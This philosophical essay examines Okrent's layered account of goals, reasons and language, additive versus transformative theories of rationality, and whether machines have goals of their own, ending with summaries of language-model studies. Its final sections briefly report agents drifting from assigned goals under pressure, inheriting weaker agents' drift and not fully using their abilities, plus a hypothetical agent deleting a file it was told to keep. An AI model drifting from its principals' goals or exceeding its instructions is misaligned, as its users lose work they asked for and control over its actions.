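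Haugeland's definition doesn't require speech. But if a speechless fisherman abandoned fishing after years of empty nets, it is hard to imagine what he could do to show that he had judged a whole way of life untenable, and hadn't merely stopped doing something that no longer fed him. To show this, he would probably need some way to represent that way of life as a whole. Language is the obvious means, though this doesn't prove that there is no other.

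The philosopher Charles Taylor explicitly connects self-interpretation with language. *Self-Interpreting Animals*, an essay in a 1985 collection, argues that how people understand some of their feelings partly determines what those feelings are. Suppose a man is ashamed of his accent, then comes to think that there is nothing shameful about it and that he has absorbed other people's snobbery. His shame may turn into anger at them, or into embarrassment that he ever minded. The feeling itself has then changed, not just his label for it. Taylor holds that feelings like shame involve a sense of what matters in a human life, and that people can have this sense only in an articulated form, which requires language.

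Taylor's self-interpretation therefore can't exist below Okrent's fifth level. He and Okrent are describing different abilities, so this doesn't refute Okrent. Someone can know what her hammer is for, and even that she is a carpenter, without having feelings that depend on how she would describe them. But if Okrent's speechless tool users are self-interpreters "in the same sense that we language users" are, as he claims, that sense leaves out much of what people usually mean by interpreting themselves.

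Research on animal memory provides a much thinner kind of self-interpretation. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001), Robert Hampton tested two monkeys. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, could choose on some trials whether to take a memory test, while on others it had to take it. The test was to pick out the picture from among several. A correct answer earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing. Declining the test earned an ordinary food pellet, which the monkeys liked less than peanuts.

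A monkey that can tell whether it remembers the picture should take the test when it remembers and settle for the pellet when it doesn't. It should do better on tests it chooses than on tests it can't avoid, and both monkeys did. They also declined the test more often on occasional trials when Hampton had shown no picture. The monkeys had to decide before the test pictures appeared, so they couldn't have been reacting to how hard the test looked.

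The monkeys, which have no speech, could apparently detect whether they had a memory to use. They may have relied on a simple signal, such as how strongly the picture had stayed with them, which wouldn't require a thought *about* a memory. Bermúdez, who holds that thoughts about thoughts require language, could treat this as one of the simpler analogues he allows animals to have.

Monitoring one's own memory comes closer than mending a hammer to what Okrent calls interpreting oneself *as intentional*. But the monkeys' ability has nothing to do with roles or communities, so he has to exclude it, along with other kinds of self-awareness that a solitary animal could have. Chimpanzees that revise a choice when their evidence turns out to be bad raise the same issue, since they too may track what they know without any grasp of who they are.

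### What old stone tools could show

Human ancestors may be the best candidates for Okrent's fourth level, if they made and repaired tools before anyone could speak. They were striking sharp flakes from stones by about 2.6 million years ago and shaping handaxes by about 1.7 million years ago. They also repaired blunt edges by reworking them.

Nobody knows when speech began, because stone tools show how they were made but not whether their makers talked. In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, Morgan and colleagues (2015) found that modern people learned to strike stone flakes better when someone taught them, particularly when the teacher could talk. This suggests that speech would have been useful to early toolmakers, but it doesn't show that they had it. People who have talked all their lives may also be unusually bad at learning without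 words.

It is also unclear whether the makers had a standard in mind. Handaxes kept broadly the same shape for over a million years and across several continents, possibly because toolmakers corrected anyone who departed from the usual form. *The Acheulean handaxe* (Corbey et al., 2016) suggests instead that the shape was partly under genetic control, as some birds' songs are. In that case, a handaxe might have more in common with a wasp's burrow than with a hammer. Even if toolmakers did correct one another, this stability is better evidence for Okrent's third level than for his fourth, because there is little sign that anyone improved the tool against the group's custom.

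Better evidence would be a series of tools in which a new form replaced an old one and did the same job better, made by people we had independent reason to think could not speak. It would also be suggestive to find a site where toolmakers had restored many broken tools to the standard form, when making a new and equally useful flake would have taken less effort. They would seem to have cared about having that kind of tool and not just a sharp edge.

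Such finds would give Okrent an actual example, where he now writes only "if such exist". Brandom does not object to speechless toolmakers as such, but he would still ask why restoring a handaxe counts as grasping what a handaxe is. To answer, Okrent would have to return to his argument about the hammer.

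## Whether reason changes the animal abilities it builds on

A cat chases a bird into a tree, loses sight of it and waits at the bottom. *From Practical Knowledge to Forms of Life* (Castañón Schroder, 2025) uses a similar example to explain the philosopher John Searle's argument that the cat's waiting would make no sense unless it wanted to eat the bird and believed the bird was still in the tree. A birdwatcher who has also lost sight of the bird and is waiting nearby believes it is there too. But even if Searle is right about the cat, her belief may be a different kind of belief from the cat's.

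Okrent claims that the lower levels can exist without the higher ones in creatures like the cat, which leaves open whether those levels are the same in a creature that also talks. On an additive view, people have the abilities of animals, unchanged in kind, plus reason. On a transformative view, reason changes what those abilities are, so a person perceives, wants and acts in a different way from any animal. Someone with a transformative view can still agree that cats have beliefs, but Brandom can't, because he denies that cats have any original intentionality.

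Transformative views threaten Okrent in a less obvious way. Okrent claims that instrumental rationality can exist without language and that language can't exist without instrumental rationality. If a cat's ability to act for reasons is different from a human's, the second claim is true only of the human ability, because speakers don't have the cat's. But the human ability may not be able to exist without language, in which case the first claim is true only of the cat's. Both claims can then be true of one ability only if there is a broader ability of which these two are varieties.

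### Coffee with milk, and horses

The philosopher Anton Ford distinguishes several ways a variety can belong to a broader kind, and Castañón Schroder explains two of them with examples. Coffee with milk is a kind of coffee in the way Ford calls accidental, because one can understand coffee and milk separately and then add them together. A horse is a kind of animal in the way he calls categorial, because nobody can get a horse by starting with an animal and adding something. The horse's legs, height and face already are the animal, not additions to it.

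He uses the distinction to ask how actions relate to mere events. When someone raises her arm, her arm goes up. On what Castañón Schroder calls the standard theory, the arm's going up is like the coffee, and a mental state such as an intention is like the milk. Ford, following Elizabeth Anscombe, thinks an action is more like the horse, with no separate ingredient that turns an event into an action.

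One can ask the same about C and H. An additive theorist thinks H is C with something added. A transformative theorist can say instead that the cat and the birdwatcher both act for reasons in the way that dogs and horses are both animals. They then have something real in common, although no part of the birdwatcher's ability is the cat's ability. This is enough for Okrent's two claims, but it doesn't fit his picture of layers, in which the bottom layer is the same whether or not there is another on top.

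Castañón Schroder defends a view of this kind about action. When someone gets up, crosses the kitchen and opens the fridge, her movements make up one action because she knows she is doing each of them to get milk. His dog climbs onto the bed and lies down next to him without any such knowledge. He argues that our judgment about dogs' form of life unites the dog's movements into an action.

Okrent could accept much of this, since he also explains an animal's goals by how its kind lives. But if our judgment supplied the unity, the dog's directedness would be derived, like a shopping list's. Okrent has to say that something about dogs makes our judgment right or wrong. Castañón Schroder also mentions the dog lying down too close to the edge and falling off, and we naturally think that the dog has failed at something even if nobody sees it.

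### Boyle's two problems

The best-known attack on additive views comes from Matthew Boyle. In *Additive Theories of Rationality*, Boyle (2016) defines them as theories that first explain what it is to perceive and desire without mentioning any capacity to reflect on reasons. They then add reflection as an independent capacity that "monitors" and "regulates" the beliefs we form because of our perceptions and the actions we take because of our desires.

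In the 2012 version of the paper, Boyle argues that these theories face two difficulties like those Descartes faced when he divided people into minds and bodies. Descartes had to explain how a mind could affect a body, and why people aren't merely lodged in their bodies as a sailor is in a ship.

Boyle calls the first difficulty the Interaction Problem. It concerns how reason can interact in the right way with capacities that are supposed to be independent of it. Spelled out, the argument looks like this:

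1. Perceiving and desiring are, in a person, what they would be if she had no capacity to reflect.
2. Reflection is a separate capacity that works on what they produce.
3. When a person believes something because she sees it, or does something because she wants to, her perception or desire gives her a reason. It doesn't merely cause the belief or the action.
4. A state that is independent of reason can cause reflection to start, but it can't by itself give the person a reason.
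5. So an additive theory can't explain how people believe and act on the basis of what they perceive and want.

Additive theorists accept the first two steps by definition, and the third is hard to deny. The fourth matters most. A driver who sees an unfamiliar warning light on the dashboard doesn't know what to do about it until she looks it up. If her eyesight were independent of her reason, seeing milk on a shelf would be a bit like this. She would notice an inclination to believe there is milk there, and then have to find out whether such inclinations are reliable. But people who see milk don't normally do this.

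Okrent can reject the fourth step. On his account, a lion can have a reason to crouch without recognising it as one. So a creature that became able to reflect would only have to recognise reasons it already had, not turn mere inclinations into reasons. This reply depends on Okrent's earlier argument that the lion's reasons are her own. If that argument succeeds, a state can be independent of reflection without being independent of reasons.

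Boyle could answer that reflection does more than inspect existing beliefs. A shopper who learns that the milk cartons on a shelf are empty display models gives up her belief that there is milk there because she sees that her evidence was bad. She doesn't just watch the belief disappear and then approve. This seems true of many human beliefs, and it would make them unlike the beliefs of any creature that couldn't think about its evidence. But the chimpanzees that switched boxes when a stone turned up also gave up a belief when the evidence for it was undermined, apparently without reflecting on the belief. They may therefore differ less from the shopper than it seems.

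The second difficulty is the Unity Problem. Boyle asks how, on an additive theory, a person is entitled to think of the animal whose perceptions and desires she oversees as "I" rather than "it". The argument has three premises:

1. On an additive theory, a rational person oversees the perceptions and desires of an animal.
2. One can oversee an animal's desires without thinking of them as one's own, as a dog owner does when he decides whether the dog may eat.
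3. A thirsty person thinks "I'm thirsty" without having to work out whose thirst it is.

So overseeing the thirst can't be what entitles her to call it hers. It isn't enough to reply that she *is* the thirsty animal, because a person can be something without thinking of it as "I". A man who sees a shabby figure in a shop mirror, for example, may not realise at first that he is looking at himself.

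Okrent avoids part of this problem because he treats a desire as a state of the whole animal that helps explain what it does. If a lion became able to ask whether to hunt, the same animal would both ask the question and want the buffalo.

He still has to explain how she could ask "Should *I* hunt?" The self-interpretation at his fourth level doesn't seem to explain this, because it means grasping the roles that make someone who they are, and being thirsty isn't a role. So he seems to need a simpler kind of self-awareness that his five levels don't mention.

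According to Roessler's *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, Boyle now separates reflection from "non-positional" self-awareness in his later book, *Transparency and Reflection*. Non-positional self-awareness is roughly the awareness that someone counting her change has of what she is doing. She attends to the coins, not to herself, but if a friend asks what she is doing, she can say at once that she is counting. Boyle regards this awareness as essential to human minds and reflection as a further accomplishment. Roessler calls this a striking "additive" element in a transformative theory and doubts that it fits with the rest of the theory.

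Asking whether reason as a whole adds to animal abilities or transforms them may be too coarse. Okrent's five levels involve four steps up, and each step could do either. For example, learning to speak might change how people perceive, while learning to reflect on their perceptions might not.

### Conant and Kant

James Conant also criticises a "layer cake" view, but a different one from the view Brandom attacked under that name. *Why Kant Is Not a Kantian* (Conant 2016) starts with the dispute between empiricists and rationalists about whether the senses or the understanding should come first in an account of knowledge. Conant argues that Kant rejected an assumption both sides shared, that each faculty can be understood by itself *as a capacity for knowledge*. Conant calls this assumption the "Layer-Cake Conception of Human Mindedness" and concentrates on Kant's case against the empiricist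 version.

On Conant's reading, Kant would deny that the senses could give someone knowledge of anything if her understanding played no part. A simple empiricist might say instead that when she looks into a glass, her senses first give her a modest piece of knowledge, acquainting her with something white, and her understanding then classifies the white stuff as milk. If Kant is right, one could not describe that first stage on its own and then add understanding to it.

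The layers in Brandom's layer cake are Dasein, equipment and bare objects, and he asks whether a community could have the first two without language. Conant's layers are sensing and understanding, and he asks whether either is intelligible without the other in a human being who knows things. A philosopher could reject Conant's layer cake and accept Brandom's if she held that human perception always involves understanding, but that this understanding can be practical, so that a carpenter without language would have it too. She could also accept Conant's and reject Brandom's if she held that human eyesight is intelligible by itself, but that nobody could use tools as tools without language. So Okrent can call himself a layer cake theorist without committing himself to the view that Conant criticises.

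Conant's conclusion also implies little about animals. He asks what human sensibility is as a source of *knowledge*, and a lion's eyes may need no understanding to guide her to a buffalo. His criticism would apply to Okrent only if he claimed that a person's perceptions are just a lion's perceptions with words added.

### A practised catch

Hubert Dreyfus and John McDowell argued about an everyday version of the same question. Dreyfus started the argument in his 2005 presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association. Sanlı (2007) discusses the address in *Builders at Opposite Poles, or Pioneers of Different Quests?* Dreyfus compares human knowledge to a building. The ground floor is perception and skilled "coping", which we share with animals and infants, and the upper floors are concepts. He accuses McDowell and others influenced by Sellars of believing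 in "upper stories all the way down".

(The terminology is confusing here, because Dreyfus calls concepts a "transformation" of coping. He means that concepts grow out of it. A transformative theorist in Boyle's sense thinks that the change also goes the other way, and that coping is different in a creature with concepts.)

Rouse, in *Coping with Intentionality*, illustrates Dreyfus's account with a softball player who runs to catch a high ball while a runner waits at third base, ready to dash for home. Watching both, she catches the ball and throws it home in one smooth movement. A fight in the stands may be bigger and louder than anything on the field, but it stays in the background. On Dreyfus's account, no mental representation or unspoken rule comes between the player and the game. She may have learned the movements one at a time, but she is clumsy as long as they remain separate steps.

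McDowell agrees that she doesn't stop to think, but he denies that her action therefore involves no concepts. In a 2007 reply to Dreyfus, he argues that a person catching a frisbee, unlike a dog catching one, is putting into practice a concept of a thing to do. The person needn't have planned the catch, but if someone asks why she did it, the question makes sense to her, even if she can only say that she felt like it.

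Dreyfus's most striking example is Chuck Knoblauch, a New York Yankees second baseman who began to miss easy throws to first base but could still make difficult ones that left him no time to think. This suggests that thinking about a throw can ruin it, but it doesn't show that the good throws involved no concepts. A fluent speaker may also stumble when she starts to think about her grammar, and nobody concludes that she otherwise talks without concepts.

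A rarer situation in softball separates the two views better. A runner on third base can try to score once a fielder catches a ball in the air, even a foul one. Suppose the score is tied in the last inning, the home team has a runner on third and nobody out, and the batter hits a long foul ball. If a fielder catches it far from home, the runner may well score and win the game. If the fielder lets it drop, the runner has to stay on third. An experienced player may let it drop without thinking, while a dog that loves catching balls would catch it.

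The player's response is as fast and absorbed as the coping Dreyfus describes, yet it depends on the score, the inning and what counts as foul, which no dog responds to. Dreyfus seems to combine the claim that people cope without thinking with the claim that they share their coping with animals, but one could be true without the other. His descriptions support the first claim much better. Rouse's examples of coping include exchanging pleasantries at a party and playing chess at grandmaster level, and he adds that people cope for the sake of being something, such as a teacher or a parent. Sanlı similarly thinks Heidegger was describing beings who take up projects and inherit a culture, not a basic level that people share with animals.

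This doesn't prove that concepts shape every part of the catch. A dog may keep its eyes on the ball and time its run in much the same way as the player. McDowell could say that even these abilities belong to an action that is conceptual as a whole, but then it isn't clear what he would mean by denying that the dog and the player share them. The player's decision to catch the ball or let it drop supports his view best.

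Brandom grouped Dreyfus with Okrent, but the two disagree about what animals and people share. Rouse explains that coping, as Dreyfus understands it, can't be directed at something that doesn't exist. Someone who reaches for a light switch that isn't there momentarily loses her grip on the situation. Coping also has no success conditions fixed in advance. By contrast, Okrent's lion can stalk a buffalo that has already left, and her belief about the wind is true or false depending on whether crouching would work. So Okrent can agree with McDowell that the softball player's catch involves beliefs, and with Dreyfus that skilled action doesn't require language.

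### What Okrent can concede

Okrent's claim about dependence requires speakers to have goals and act for reasons, but not to be in the same states as lions or wasps. His model already includes something like a transformation. A lion, unlike a wasp, can pursue a goal that none of its kind has had before, so acting for reasons has changed what goals a creature can have and how it can pursue them. Lions are still goal-directed, and nobody takes this change as evidence that goal-directedness itself differs between wasps and lions.

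He can say the same about people. The cat and the birdwatcher both want something, have a view about where it is, and can change what they do if that view turns out to be wrong. The test for rats' desires would also work on people. One could let someone eat as much chocolate as she liked, then see whether she still pressed a button to get more. A transformative theorist can reply that passing the same test doesn't make two abilities the same in kind, just as birds and bats both fly but have differently built wings. That is true, but hunting insects in mid-air requires flight, whichever kind of wing provides it. If the dependence between levels is similar, it can hold even when the abilities differ in kind.

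Okrent also thinks that language makes the content of human beliefs more precise. Suppose the cat expects a bird and the birdwatcher expects a female chaffinch. Any situation that would prove the birdwatcher right would also prove the cat right, but a male chaffinch would prove only the cat right. In a case like this, language has narrowed the content of the belief without replacing it with something unrelated.

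Other cases don't fit this pattern. A cat has no vaguer version of the desire to keep a promise. And if Taylor is right that a man's shame can turn into anger when he understands it differently, words can change some feelings into different ones. Okrent can accept these examples, because his claim requires only that speakers also have goals and reasons of the kind they share with animals, not that every human state has an animal counterpart.

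A hunger strike is harder to classify. An additive theorist can say that the striker has the same urge to eat as a starving lion, but something else in her holds it back. A transformative theorist can say that her hunger, unlike the lion's, has become something she weighs up and decides against. Her refusal to eat is consistent with both views. But on Okrent's account, her hunger is a desire for food because it would explain her eating if she gave up the strike, and both sides can agree that it would explain this.

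### What people and animals would still share

Some critics think that a transformative view implies that animals don't perceive at all. *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, the abstract of a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, argues that if non-rational animals don't perceive in precisely the sense in which rational ones do, they don't perceive. It says that defenders of the transformative view go wrong because they fail to separate two aspects of how rational creatures use their senses, which it calls epistemic and reflective. On one reading, this is the difference between seeing that the kettle is boiling and considering whether to trust one's eyes, and only the second obviously requires reflection.

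Transformative theorists can answer with the example of the horse. A dog and a horse are animals in exactly the same sense, although they are different kinds of animal. Cats and people could likewise perceive in the same sense but in different ways. But transformative theorists then have to say what that sense is. Their description must be true of cats, so it can't mention reflecting on reasons, and additive theorists will reply that this is the description they wanted to begin with. The two sides would still disagree about whether it picks out a part of the human mind or only a respect in which human and animal minds are alike. This disagreement is real, but much narrower than the original one.

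A transformative theorist could deny that animal and human perception have anything in common. "Perceive" would then apply to cats and people much as "bank" applies to rivers and money. This would preserve the difference between them, but experiments on rats would be a guide to human habits only by coincidence. The theorist would also struggle to say what happens to a baby who watches a toy above her cot and, a year or two later, asks for it by name. Either she would stop perceiving in one sense and start perceiving in another, or she would have had the human kind of perception all along, before she could reflect on anything.

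The milder version avoids these difficulties and still gives Okrent the common kind he needs. But it means he can't infer what a human mind would be like without language from what a lion's mind is like. A woman who lost her speech after a stroke might go on cooking and mending things, but it would be a mistake to treat her as a model of a tool user who never had language. She learned to do these things among people who talked, and that may still affect her abilities.

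## Whether a machine can have goals and reasons of its own

In a 1996 paper about Heidegger, eleven years before *Rational Animals*, Okrent asked whether computers could have minds. He denies that having a mind could simply be running a certain program, but thinks it is an open question whether a machine that runs a program might also have a mind.

Okrent's argument begins with Heidegger, whom he read at the time as requiring that anything with intentionality act for ends and use tools as its community thinks it should. A program determines what a machine will do, since it assigns an output to every input and internal state. But an agent can act for an end that never comes about, and it can also produce a result it wasn't aiming at. Someone who digs a pond may strike oil without having dug for it. So even a complete record of a system's inputs and outputs doesn't determine what the system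 is trying to do.

Tools raise the same problem. The right use of a hammer depends on the right use of nails and boards, so explaining how a hammer should be used leads only to how other things should be used, never to a list of things that will happen.

Searle had reached a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following rules about the shapes of the characters. However good his answers are, he doesn't understand them, so Searle concludes that following a program isn't enough for meaning. His underlying reason is that meaning requires consciousness, which implies that a machine without consciousness has no mind, whatever it does. Okrent argues that meaning requires acting for ends. Whether something acts for ends depends on its behavior and surroundings, so a machine could perhaps qualify.

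In a series of works beginning with *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus used Heidegger to argue that a digital computer was at least very unlikely ever to think. Okrent agrees that no program could define thinking, but finds nothing in Heidegger to show that a computer is unlikely to think. The best argument he can find for Dreyfus is that two things may make the same movements with different intentions. Raising a hand is a bid at an auction but a request to speak in a classroom, so a machine that copied someone's every movement wouldn't automatically have her mind. Okrent accepts this but points out that the machine might still have a mind. Following rules for symbols is a separate matter from generally doing what one should because one should, and one thing could do both. He thinks the only way to find out is to try to build such a machine, and he allows that people may turn out to be machines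 of this kind.

### The condition of being alive

In *Rational Animals*, Okrent claims that only organic agents act for the sake of an end. Read literally, this means that no machine has goals unless it is alive. If Okrent is also right that each level requires all the lower ones, a machine that isn't alive can't act for reasons, use tools as tools, interpret itself or make assertions, however well it plays chess or talks.

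This doesn't contradict the 1996 paper, because being alive is also independent of running a program. If surgeons could replace a lion's brain with a chip that kept her hunting and eating, she would be a living agent that ran a program. But this view gives machines much less scope to be agents than the 1996 paper seemed to.

In Okrent's account, being alive makes one system of goals the right one to attribute to a lion, whereas any system attributed to a boulder would be invented. If something other than life could make one system of goals the right one for a machine, Okrent would need another reason to require life.

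The most obvious source of a machine's goals is its design. An engineer builds a record changer to play records in turn, so a changer that jams has failed. Okrent denies that such an instrument has ends of its own, and the standard it fails to meet does seem to belong to the engineer and the owner. But a goal can be one's own even if it began as somebody else's. Breeders made sheepdogs keen to herd because farmers wanted herding dogs, yet the desire to round up sheep is the dog's own. That desire would explain what the dog does even if every farmer lost interest in sheep. So design may cause a thing to have goals, but having goals must consist in something other than being designed.

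A machine might also maintain itself. A thermostat whose battery fails in the cold, for example, would keep itself running by keeping the room warm. A candle flame also sustains itself through its activity, and the thermostat seems no better a candidate for having goals. Barandiaran and Rama's requirement that living things make their own parts would exclude the thermostat, but not a robot that found its own energy and built and replaced all its parts. Such a robot would do everything an agent must do according to Okrent's argument about boulders and lions, and calling it "not organic" would only describe what it was made of.

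In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) defends a much weaker condition. In goal-directed behaviour, many different starting points lead to the same end, as when a football that could have been anywhere in the stadium ends up in the net. She argues that this happens only in an open system whose entropy (roughly, its disorder) decreases. She concludes that goal-directed behaviour "requires metabolism, even if conducted by non-living agents". This is metabolism in a very broad sense, and it can't replace Okrent's condition, because a marble that gives off its energy as heat and settles at the bottom of a bowl seems to have it too.

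### Training as a source of goals

A system's learning history is a better candidate. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. On this theory, a bird's peck at a red pellet counts as an action if the bird has learned to peck whenever its visual system is in a certain state, and has learned this partly because that state correlates with the presence of red pellets.

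Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, meets the same standard. During training, it outputs a category for each image, receives the correct label, and adjusts its connections to make the right answer more likely. It learns to answer "panda" because one of its internal patterns correlates with pictures of pandas. Yet AlexNet isn't pursuing anything; it has the function of sorting images the way a heart has the function of pumping blood.

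He contrasts AlexNet with a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. The program received points as a reward, but nobody told it the correct move. Each move also affected what it would face next. To do well, it had to learn that a move that earns nothing now may lead to points later.

The program rates each action *a* in each situation *s* with a number *Q*(*s*, *a*), its estimate of the total reward to come. After acting, it corrects this estimate in proportion to

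*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the rating of the best action in the new situation, and *γ* makes later rewards count for less. Suppose picking up a key earns no points, and the program rates it at 2. With the key in hand, it can open a door, which it rates at 10. If *γ* is 0.9, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so its rating for picking up the key rises. Eventually it picks up keys because of what they lead to.

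On Butlin's view, a system has goals if and only if its outputs come from learning that is sensitive in this way to their consequences. The system's history then determines which goal is the right one to attribute, because what earned reward in the past explains how the system behaves now. Like Okrent, he attributes goals to the whole system and not to its parts. He says he isn't describing what it is to have a goal in mind, so his account covers at most Okrent's first level.

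Okrent could object that success makes no difference to the program. If engineers stop training it and it then loses every game, it goes on as before, whereas a lion that keeps failing to catch prey starves. But the digger wasp gains nothing for herself by stocking a nest either. The best reason for counting that goal as hers was that stocking nests is part of a cycle that keeps wasps of her kind going. Training is also a cycle, in which actions that lead to reward become more frequent and so bring more reward.

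Engineers choose a machine's reward, whereas nobody chose what wasps need. But if a sheepdog's desire to herd is its own even though people bred it to herd, this difference doesn't settle whether a machine's goals are its own. So it seems reasonable to accept that training can give a machine goals in the thin sense that applies to wasps. Butlin is stricter than Okrent in other respects, because he follows Dretske in requiring learning and doesn't count plants as agents.

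### Four machines

A thermostat set to 20 degrees has no goal of its own on any of these accounts. To have one, it would have to aim at 20 degrees for some reason other than its owner's setting of the dial. It would make a mistake of its own if it heated a warm room because it took the room to be cold. A thermostat does heat a warm room when a draught cools its sensor, but this is a mistake only because the owner cares about the temperature of the room. If the target is the temperature of the sensor, the thermostat is working correctly.

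A traditional chess program is harder to dismiss. It searches possible moves and replies, and scores the resulting positions by rules its programmers wrote. If it has a goal, the obvious one is winning. Suppose it looks eight moves ahead, takes a pawn, and loses its queen on the ninth. If winning is its goal, taking the pawn was a mistake, and the program responds by searching again from the new position. It also finds good moves in positions nobody has seen before. By Okrent's two marks, flexibility and the correction of mistakes, it acts for reasons.

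But if someone reversed the scores, the program would try just as hard to lose, and nothing about the program would make this wrong. Butlin wouldn't count it as an agent either, because it hasn't learned anything. Okrent claims that instrumental rationality depends on having goals of one's own, so the program would be a counterexample if it acted for reasons. He can reply that the reasons belong to the people who made or use it. Brandom says the same about dogs, so Okrent has to rely on his account of goals to explain why this is true of the program but not of dogs.

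Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent earns points for reaching treasure, which is always by the right-hand wall during training. Someone moves the treasure, and the agent runs to the wall anyway. It may have been trying to reach the treasure and gone to the wrong place, or it may have been trying to reach the wall. Its behaviour in training fits both explanations. Butlin ties goals to reward, so on his account its goal was points, and running to the wall is its own mistake. This resembles Okrent's verdict on plankton that follow a lamp into the path of a fish. If the agent keeps running to the wall, it has a goal but no way to correct itself, like the wasp in the popular story. An agent that found no treasure there and began to look elsewhere would come closer to acting for reasons.

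A language-model agent uses a language model to choose a series of actions, such as typing commands, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. According to Butlin, a model that has only learned to predict the next word of existing texts doesn't have goals, because its outputs during training don't affect what it reads next. But developers also train models by reinforcement, and rewarding a model for completing whole tasks could give it goals in Butlin's sense.

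It isn't obvious what a machine's own goals would be. Suppose an agent is prompted to tidy a folder. Its training rewarded carrying out many different requests, so its own goal might be to do whatever it is prompted to do, with tidying the folder as its current way of pursuing that goal. If it was told to remove only duplicates and deleted a file it wrongly took for one, it would have made a mistake of its own. If it then found that there was no other copy and restored the file, it would be correcting the mistake as an agent acting for reasons does. If it instead stopped tidying and began to do something else, it would be much harder to say whether it had made a mistake or changed its aim.

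### How hard language models try

A system may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it isn't really pursuing it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

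A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it does badly.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, with errors of around 10 per cent. A tower of two blocks chosen at random would average 15 cm. A model that reached 17 cm when its measuring skill would let it reach 18 would score (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. To estimate what a model could do, the researchers asked it only to find the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of an agent that made errors of this size and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

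They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

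These models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. A more important limit here, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the model to keep its answers short, and a model that measures each block once may be pursuing brevity very well. Researchers can instead let models choose their own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models choose different goals from people. But a model that picks a goal because someone asked it to may still be carrying out an instruction.

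Another approach is to test whether an agent sticks to its goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) followed agents over more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) and found that all of them tended to drift under pressure from competing goals. The drift was linked to a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text they had already processed. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that more recent agents resisted this pressure well when told to maximise the profits of an imaginary hedge fund. But when they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. This might show that they held the goal only weakly, or they may have treated the weaker agents' record as evidence of what their user now wanted, as a new employee might.

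The plans that agents write down are weaker evidence. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), language models played Risk, a board game about conquering territory. Gemini explicitly mentioned the final objective in 58.5 per cent of its plans, Claude in 3.1 per cent and GPT-5.1 in 0.4 per cent. Across all the models, players gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when their plans mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns. But Gemini mentioned the objective more often as it got closer to winning, when gains may have been easier. On Okrent's view, an agent can also have an objective without ever mentioning it, as a lion does.

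### Mistakes on the agent's own map

Okrent's lion can have a reason to crouch even when she is wrong about the wind. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for something similar in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model had to move one step at a time to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15, with the whole grid in view.

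The researchers trained a second, much smaller network to decode from the model's internal activity how the model represented each square. This second network identified around 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It located the agent and the goal to within about two squares on average, but was worse at walls. The researchers then calculated the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate, ranging from 37.4 per cent in the most maze-like grids to 88.4 per cent in fairly open ones.

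If the model was using this map, many of its errors were like the lion's, sensible steps towards the goal given a false view of the situation. But with only four possible moves, some errors would fit a wrong map by luck. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, at about 87 against 82.5 per cent, though the researchers suggest that they lost information by reducing a blurred impression of the agent and the goal to one square each. And when they altered the model's internal activity directly, its moves changed only if they altered all its layers at once and at certain points in the text. So the second network may have found information that the model contains but doesn't use in this form.

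A further experiment resembles the test on rats and devalued food. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it collected the key in only 17 per cent of runs, so it seems to have treated the key mostly as a means. But of the few wrong moves it made without the door, 75 per cent were towards the useless key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training texts to connect keys with progress in games, which would make these moves more like an overtrained rat's habit than the pursuit of a second goal.

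Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, changed the value of the outcome instead. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings predicted further choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy. The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The researchers told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

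Other language models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without knowing what the prompt had promised. Leaving out ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models that wrote the entries could do better work, since their entries won 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt urged them to try hard. They also took some account of consequences. When success would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries for which the prompt mentioned no sponsor.

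Rats that had come to dislike their pellets pressed the lever less. These models, however, worked as well for outcomes they ranked low as for those they ranked high, so the rankings don't seem to be desires in Okrent's sense, at least when the task is writing. The models may have treated the sponsor as fictional, whereas the rats had eaten the pellets. Urging the models to try hard had a strong effect, which fits the idea that their goal, if they have one, is to do what the prompt asks.

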